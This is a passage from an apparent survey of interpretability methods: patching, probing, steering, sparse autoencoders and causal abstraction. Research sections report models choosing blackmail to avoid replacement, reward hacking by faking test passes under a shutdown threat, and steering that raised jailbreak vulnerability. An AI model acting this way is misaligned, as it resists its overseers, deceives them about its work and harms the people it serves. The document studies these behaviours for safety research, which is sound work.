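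For the same reason, the right measure of a layer's importance depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete a layer needs its total effect, because the deployed model will also compensate for its absence, whereas explaining an ordinary prediction requires knowing what the layer contributed when it was present.

### Why the two directions disagree

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference between restoring and corrupting a component. Let Y(r, m) be the outcome when the rest of the network starts from prompt r and the component's activation comes from prompt m, where 1 is the clean prompt and 0 is the corrupted one. Later layers respond to the combination.

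restoring effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

corrupting effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

interaction = corrupting effect − restoring effect

For h₁, the interaction is −1 in the network where either unit suffices, 1 where both are needed and 0 where the output is the average of the two units. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the restoring effect the pure indirect effect and the corrupting effect the natural indirect effect. Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the restoring effect.

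They measured both effects for the indirect-object circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three-name prompts as the corrupted versions. The table gives the results in logits for four heads, labelled by layer and head number.

| Head | Group | Restoring effect | Corrupting effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
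| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads by restoring effect but twelfth by corrupting effect. Head 8.6 ranks first by corrupting effect but 133rd by restoring effect. A researcher who ran the experiment in only one direction and kept the top few heads could easily miss either the heads that write the answer or the heads that guide them.

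The effects behind these averages also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across prompt pairs was larger than the size of its average.

The interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most

(change in component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

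where the curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. Similar prompts make the first two factors small. When clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the restoring and corrupting effects ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the three-name prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

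This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. Their head experiments changed a single pronoun, which left little room for interaction. But small changes can also hide a component's role. Swapping the two names in the indirect-object sentences raised the correlation to 0.919 but made the Induction heads look unimportant, because both prompts still contained a repeated name.

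Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 small transformers that researchers use as benchmarks for circuit discovery. A compiler had built these transformers from known programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero, so a method that finds the right components in these benchmarks could still fail on a trained language model.

### Groups of components

Interactions also make it risky to add up the effects of separate heads. Corrupting the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted.

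Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results are evidence against using negative interactions to identify backups, even though a backup contributes less while the rest of the network is working. All four backups that resemble Name Movers have negative interactions, but the effects of three of them barely changed when the researchers corrupted the Name Movers first. The effect of head 10.2, which has only a small negative interaction, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

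Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct effects after mean ablation, so the difference may be due to the effect measured or the replacement value used. Either way, the more reliable test for a backup is to disable the main components before measuring the candidate, as Gong and colleagues do.

Kadu and colleagues recommend a similar check before reusing a head's measured effect in an explanation of a whole circuit. Suppose an S-Inhibition head A feeds into a Name Mover B. Patching A alone lets B change in response, so it does not reveal whether a fixed change to B would still have the same effect. To find out, they calculate

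T = Y(A and B changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

with B forced to keep its original output in the second run. If T is zero, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed.

In Kadu and colleagues' first set of experiments on GPT-2 small, T was typically about 2.6% of B's usual effect, though the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. This is compatible with the large interaction for head 9.9, because Kadu and colleagues changed only one other head, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the rest of the network's input. The small value also does not mean that S-Inhibition is unimportant to the Name Movers. A's main role in the circuit is to change what B writes, and forcing B's output prevents this.

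Testing every pair this way would take a lot of compute, but patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions takes only 290 runs per pair of prompts, including the two unpatched runs. A large gap between the directions shows which heads need further tests, so this is a sensible first step. Kadu and colleagues also advise researchers to use the same range of replacement values when comparing two kinds of patching. In 105 of their 185 runs, patching two components together seemed worse than patching them separately at detecting some differences between possible mechanisms. After they matched the ranges, it seemed worse in only nine runs.

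## Testing whether a feature found inside the network is used

Researchers often ask whether a network uses a particular property, such as a word's part of speech. They usually start by training a probe, but an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the property. Suppose Network A's hidden layer has two units, one that copies the shadow and one that copies the tag, and the output depends only on the shadow unit. A probe could read the tag from this layer perfectly, even though the tag has no effect on any prediction.

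Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina". Every object a person can see must be recoverable from the signals in the retina, but the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, a layer cannot contain information about the input that the layer before it lacked, so a powerful enough probe can read from an early layer anything it can read from a late one. Probes can still guide interventions by identifying a pattern of activations, which the researcher then changes while watching the output.

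### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did much better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal is

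h′ = h − (h·w)w

where h is the activation and h·w is its component along w. Finally, they used the altered activations to predict words. Any large change to the activations could do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
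|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. This is a clear case of information that is present but unused, at least for this task and at this layer. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

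### What else the erasure removes

Erasing a property also erases whatever correlates with it. Suppose Network A has only one hidden unit, which copies the shadow. A probe can still guess the tag correctly from the shadow on 80% of scans. To prevent this, the researcher has to delete the shadow, which also stops the network's output from varying. Someone who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that Network A uses the tag.

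Elazar and colleagues' other control can detect this mistake. They gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the final layer. If the erasure removed only the property, accuracy should recover. In the scan example, the network would reproduce only 80% of its original decisions with the tag restored, so the erasure must have removed something else. For grammatical relations in BERT, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. A full recovery is weaker evidence that only the property was removed, because retraining with the labels also improved the intact network by three to four points.

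*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments and compares the original method with two more targeted ones. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average activation for all the other labels to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. The table gives BERT's word accuracy for grammatical relations.

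| Method | Directions removed | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The original method failed the control this time, since random removal did more damage, but the comparison was close to meaningless. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions cover the whole space and removing them deletes everything, while the classifiers' directions partly repeat one another and leave something behind. With only 41 directions, random removal does almost no damage and the comparison becomes informative. Both newer methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but they reduce accuracy by about 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

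Even LEACE guarantees only that linear probes will fail to detect the erased property. If a property is present when exactly one of two units is active, a linear probe may not detect it, but a later layer can still compute it.

### Steering and its controls

Erasure tests whether a network needs a piece of information. Steering tests what happens when a researcher adds more of it:

h′ = h + αnv

where v is a direction of length 1, n is the typical size of an activation at that layer and α is the strength. A negative α steers the other way, which is not the same as erasing. If an activation has a component of 3 along v, erasing sets it to 0, but subtracting 5 leaves it at −2.

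A change in behaviour after steering has several possible explanations, and each calls for its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of this size would have had the same effect | Random directions of equal size |
| The effect appears only when the activations are far outside their usual range | A range of strengths, starting small |
| The intervention disrupts the behaviour whichever way it pushes | Suppression as well as amplification |
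| The intervention damages the network in general | Unrelated tasks |

The same controls apply to erasing a direction or switching off a feature. In these cases, testing a range of strengths means removing a quarter or half of the component before removing all of it.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that the researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders propose features without labels. They are based on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and activating only a few at a time. The autoencoder approximates an activation x as

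x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a feature's direction and each z is how active the feature is. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activity, so most of the z's are zero. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. To switch a feature off, a researcher subtracts its term from the activation. To switch it on, the researcher adds a multiple of its direction, which is a form of steering.

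Researchers at OpenAI used such features to look for the causes of bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model whose training on inaccurate health advice had made it misbehave in unrelated conversations too. Their dictionary had about two million features, too many to test one by one. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer:

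contribution ≈ −(slope of the loss) × (activity − average activity)

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability. If the slope for a feature is −0.5 and its activity is 4 above average, returning it to average should raise the loss by about 2, which makes the answer about seven times less likely. A feature with a slope of −2 could affect the answer more strongly, but if its activity is already average, its score is zero. The score therefore picks out features that contributed to the actual answer, rather than those that merely could have. This calculation assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the two levels of activity.

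The researchers kept the 100 features whose contributions differed most between bad and good answers. To test them by steering, they suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model, amplified it in a well-behaved one, and compared the effects with the typical range for random features. Many of the 100 had effects outside that range. These features also did better than 100 others chosen because their activity differed most between the two models, which is only a correlation with the misbehaviour.

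The same feature ranked first in this experiment and in another about a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because the steered answers were aggressive and often violent in tone. A grader would probably mark such answers as misaligned whatever caused the original model to misbehave, so amplification alone is weak evidence of the original cause. The feature's high contribution scores on answers the model wrote without steering are better evidence.

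### Feature descriptions and random networks

Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a description. They then test whether a model that sees only the description can tell which words activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly in the larger models.

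A feature can have a good description even in a network that has learned nothing, because a random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, which makes a feature that responds to one word easy to find and describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's pattern with fresh noise every time it occurred, the scores for the descriptions fell almost to chance. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random networks kept responding to one or a few, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

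Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In one version, training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned. "Random" therefore slightly overstates that version's handicap. Even so, a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units of computation.

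They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. So failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks one.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

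Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a prominent recent study that uses steering to test internal representations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions such as desperation and calm.

They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward for each emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes affected the measurements. They acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

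Several checks suggest that the vectors represent more than emotional vocabulary. In one, the prompts differed only in how much of the painkiller Tylenol a user reported taking. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell.

The next experiment compared correlation with intervention. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores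 by an average of 212 points, enough to turn an even chance of being chosen into about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303 points, enough to reduce an even chance to about 15%.

They repeated this with 35 vectors, and the steering effects closely followed the original correlations (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than a result from any single vector, because a generally disruptive intervention would not reproduce the whole pattern of correlations. However, the steering strength was 0.5, so each intervention was half as large as a typical activation.

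In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant that learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give rates of 72% with more desperation and less calm, and 0% in the opposite direction.

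The vectors had similar effects on reward hacking, which here means passing a programming task's tests without solving the task. The researchers gave the model tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

Reducing the "nervous" vector raised the blackmail rate, which helps rule out the simpler explanation that any unpleasant emotion makes blackmail more likely. The "angry" vector increased blackmail at moderate strength, but at high strength the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Testing only one strength could have suggested either that anger increases blackmail or that it does not, and counting only blackmail would have missed the disclosure.

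### What the result says about unsteered behaviour

Steering shows that desperation can change the rate of blackmail, but not whether it contributes to the 22% rate that occurs without steering. In two hypothetical models, each unit along the "desperate" direction adds 0.221 to the log-odds of blackmail. The scenario raises the component along this direction from its usual value of 0 to 2 in Model 1, but leaves it at 0 in Model 2.

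| Intervention on the "desperate" component | Blackmail in Model 1 | Blackmail in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% |
| Add 10 | 72% | 72% |
| Subtract 10 | 3% | 3% |
| Reset to its usual value | 15% | 22% |

Steering in either direction gives the same results in Model 1 as in Model 2. Only the reset shows that desperation contributes to ordinary blackmail in Model 1 but not in Model 2. If resetting never causes blackmail that would not otherwise have happened, the probability of necessity in Model 1 is (22 − 15)/22, or about 30%.

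Anthropic's recordings suggest that Claude resembles Model 1. Without steering, activity along the "desperate" vector jumped as the model reasoned about how little time remained and chose blackmail. In a programming task, it rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. These correlations show that the direction is active at the relevant moments, but measuring how much it contributes would require an experiment like the reset.

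The timing is also ambiguous. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, so part of the rise could come from the model writing a desperate-sounding argument. That text then becomes input and can itself influence the decision. The reward-hacking results suggest that the vectors can also affect behavior without emotional wording. Reducing "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters along with the cheating, but increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, sometimes with composed reasoning and no visible emotion.

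Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross think the term still goes too far. They argue that the vectors may represent what emotion words mean, and that real emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. This objection to the name is reasonable, but it does not affect the causal result. Their claim that the model shows no narrowing of attention needs its own experiment, because attention heads read the residual stream, and adding a vector to it can change what later heads attend to.

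### Replications in smaller models

*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, used the same blackmail scenario. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added, 91% with calm subtracted and 82% with calm added. The order matches Anthropic's, but the highest and lowest rates differ by only nine points. With 100 runs per condition, that difference would fall just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

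*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports a more complicated result for Gemma-2-2B. The model had failed a programming task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again, but it could fake a pass by changing a setting. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of runs. Adding a combination of "calm" and "confident" raised the rate to 44%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 4%. With 50 runs per condition, chance could plausibly explain the rise, but the fall is much stronger evidence of an effect. On a similar task where the model could copy a stored answer, it cheated in 46% of runs without steering, and steering in either direction lowered the rate, to 8% and 0%.

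The post then tried to suppress cheating with a different kind of direction, taken from a probe trained to recognise cheating from activations during the response. Subtracting this direction while the model wrote new answers did not consistently lower the cheating rate. One likely reason is that the probe detected an effect of the decision to cheat, and removing that effect need not change the decision. The probe's signal peaked about halfway through cheating responses, when the model might already have been writing the code for the fake pass. Distributed alignment search trains a direction on the results of interventions, so it does not choose the direction only for how well it predicts.

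Switching on a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with cheating raised cheating by about 25 points, and switching it off also raised cheating by about 25 points. The first result alone would have looked like proof that the feature causes cheating. The post's explanation is that either change disrupts the model's reasoning.

These results deserve less weight than Anthropic's. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models. The two models that judged whether a response was cheating also agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the main task without steering, the post gives a cheating rate of 26% in the steering experiment, but 80% or 33% in the suppression experiment, depending on the judge. The failure to suppress cheating could therefore be partly due to noisy measurement.

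### Side effects

A steering vector can change more than its name suggests. The same post describes a direction built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions and made geometrically independent of "calm". Steering along this direction still shifted the responses towards "calm", by about half as much as it shifted them along the intended direction. The post suggests that the steered model wrote slightly calmer text, which then affected its later activations. Strong steering can also push activations into combinations that never occur in ordinary use.

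Tests on unrelated tasks catch general damage, but they can miss changes in closely related behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. Every method they tried reduced these refusals without harming the models' general abilities, and the models still refused openly harmful requests. But all the methods made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which a test set of ordinary questions and plainly worded harmful requests would have missed.

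## Testing a complete proposed mechanism

Steering and erasure test one direction at a time. An explanation of a whole computation must also specify what each part receives, what it calculates and where the result goes. Researchers test such an explanation by writing it as a small structural causal model, then checking whether the network and the small model respond the same way to matching interventions.

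### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third, which gives the model

A = x + y

output = A + z

The network contains activations but nothing labelled A. The hypothesis therefore needs a map, τ, that converts the activation at some location L into a value of A, and the network's output into an answer. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if

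τ(N(u, do(L = l))) = M(u, do(A = τ(l)))

for every input u and every activation l, where N is the network and M is the small model. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the small model.

The small model can have far fewer connections than the network. For example, z has no influence on A in the model above, but the activation at L may still vary with z, as long as that variation does not affect the output.

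### Interchange interventions

Nobody can test every possible activation, so researchers use values that the network produces on real inputs. An interchange intervention on the adding network has five steps.

1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. In the small model, calculate A for the source, which is 9. Run the base input with A set to 9, which gives 9 + 3 = 12.
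3. Run the network on the source and save the activation at L.
4. Run the network on the base, overwriting the activation at L with the saved one.
5. Check whether the network's output is 12.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary activation patching, but step 2 supplies an exact prediction, so the output has to match it, not just change. The table shows what the network would return if L carried something other than the sum.

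| What L contributes to the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x, y and z | 15 | 12 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

Testing with the source (4, 2, 6) cannot distinguish the sum from x alone, because y is 2 in both the base and the source. Three digits give only 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could check every pair.

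### Scoring partial success

Networks that perform realistic tasks seldom match a small model on every pair. Researchers usually measure the match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines IIA as the share of interventions for which the network and the small model give the same answer. When researchers sample the pairs, IIA has a margin of error like any other average.

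The task in the 2021 paper was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, when the sentences contain words such as "every", "no" and "not". A version of BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues proposed that BERT compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. They sampled 1,000 examples and tried all million ordered pairs at each candidate location. They used a stricter measure, the largest set of examples in which every pair matches in both directions. For almost every proposed step, BERT matched the small model on a substantial subset, while the subsets for the LSTM were much smaller.

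Probes trained to detect the relation between the two sentences' object phrases succeeded at nearly every location, but the interventions succeeded at only a few.

### When a variable is spread across neurons

The 2023 paper uses a tiny network to show how a correct mechanism can fail the test. The network receives p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It computes

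h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is positive. The network is always right, because the output is 0.08 when both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise.

Suppose a researcher proposes that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting p to 1 should change the answer to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 for the source, so copying it into the base run gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false".

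The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives two new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

If the researcher replaces y₁ instead of h₁ and then undoes the rotation, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, which gives the correct answer, "true". The table compares the two interventions over all 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

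| Intervention | Matches among all 16 pairs | Matches among the 4 pairs where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| Replace h₁ | 15 | 3 |
| Replace y₁ | 16 | 4 |

Replacing h₁ has an IIA of 94%, which needs to be compared with the 75% scored by doing nothing. To rule out successes that doing nothing would also achieve, the 2021 paper required each matching set to include at least one pair for which the intervention should change the answer.

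### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, the researcher doesn't know the rotation, so distributed alignment search finds one by training. The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates should hold each variable. The search starts with a random rotation, performs interchange interventions on the chosen coordinates, and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the small model's predictions, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

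The search still requires someone to propose the small model. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss causal structure.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The table gives the IIA of three hypotheses about a network with 16 units per layer. Chance is about 0.50.

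| Proposed intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search through groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60 for the top hypothesis in layer 1, so the rotation found structure that this search missed. However, these figures come from the same data that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. Figures from new data would be stronger evidence.

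Even a perfect score doesn't show how the network stores a variable. In another experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The search found directions in layer 9 that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search within those directions isolated the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT had stored the identities of the two words rather than the result of comparing them. In the network that compares objects, a similar search for the first object's identity reached an IIA of only 0.51, so that network appeared to store the result of the comparison.

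### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test that makes every replacement that shouldn't affect the behaviour if the hypothesis is correct, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

In the adding example, the hypothesis could be that the output depends only on x + y at location L and on z at another location. For the input (1, 2, 3), this allows two kinds of replacement:

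- The activation at L can come from any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8).
- The activation at any location outside the hypothesis can come from any input at all.

The output should still be 6. If L carried only x, taking its activation from (3, 0, 8) would change the output to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. If L did nothing and the sum reached the output by another route, changing L would have no effect, but replacing the activations along the real route would change the output. Both kinds of replacement are forms of resample ablation. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes these replacements throughout the network in the same run. The score compares the average loss after scrubbing with the original loss.

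The test depends only on which inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If a hypothesis claimed that every activation represents the entire input, no two inputs would be equivalent. The algorithm would have nothing to replace, and this useless hypothesis would pass. A good score is therefore meaningful only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

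### Several mechanisms can pass

Suppose a network copies x, y and z into three hidden units and adds all three in a single step. If a researcher replaces the first two units together, the output always matches that of a model that adds x and y first, and if they replace the last two, it always matches that of a model that adds y and z first. Both models have an IIA of 100%, although the network never calculates either sum separately. Looking for smaller parts would reveal the problem, as it did for BERT, because the first unit alone carries x.

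In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many rival mechanisms can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then searched for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by testing every subnetwork and keeping those that gave the right answers by themselves. They then listed the ways of interpreting each circuit's units as logic gates. A single unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2, so it acts as an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.5 and as an AND gate with a cutoff of 1.5. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

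They then started from the algorithm, taking two logical formulas for exclusive-or and searching for groups of units that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect alignments, at least one for each formula.

The numbers grew quickly in larger networks trained on various logic gates. The table gives the median number of explanations per network, leaving out networks where the search found none.

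| Search | 2 units per hidden layer | 5 units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. The circuit search skipped the densest subnetworks, so the true counts are higher.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the same gate placed in different units counts as a different explanation, and some of those units may be redundant copies. Two binary inputs also allow only four combinations, apart from noise, which leaves few chances to rule out an explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

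More complex data may still allow many explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which are three units wide. A language model's much richer task might rule out more explanations, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

### A flexible map can align any network with any algorithm

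A rotation can only combine activations linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives each input a different activation, so no information about the input disappears.
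3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Under these assumptions, some reversible map makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention, whatever the network really does.

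The reason is roughly that each input produces a distinct activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover which base and source the researcher combined. The combined state usually corresponds to no ordinary input, so the map can convert it into any activation, including one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only outputs the answer.

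The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as flexible maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps again did much worse in layer 3, but the flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible maps even reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. However, IIA stayed near 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, probably because the maps were still not flexible enough.

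The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task, in which "A and B … A gave to" should end with B, and "A and B … B gave to" should end with A. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names recur. Flexible maps scored 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. A perfect score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

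### Making the test harder to pass

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, as expected if the map finds something the model learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. They can also miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A researcher can at least choose the type of map before seeing the results and report it as part of the estimand.

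The test data should include names, numbers or objects that were not in the map's training data. The flexible maps worked on new sentences that used names from training, but their scores were low when the names were also new, so holding out random pairs is not enough.

Random networks provide another comparison. When Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on small random networks, the IIA did not rise above chance. It did rise when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. A fair comparison therefore uses a random network of the same size and the same type of map, trained for the same amount. This check would immediately expose the problem with the perfect scores on the indirect-object task, since a trained model cannot score above 100%.

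None of these measures guarantees a single explanation, and neither does choosing the simplest one. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not identify one candidate in their experiments. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable for predicting or controlling behaviour. For the network that adds three copied digits, each model correctly predicts the effect of replacing its pair of units, but neither is acceptable to someone who wants to know the order in which the network adds.

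Researchers who accept a class of explanations can report what those explanations share. They can also look for interventions for which the explanations predict different results, as Khanzadeh and colleagues do, and keep only the explanations whose predictions match what happens.

### Results on a shared benchmark

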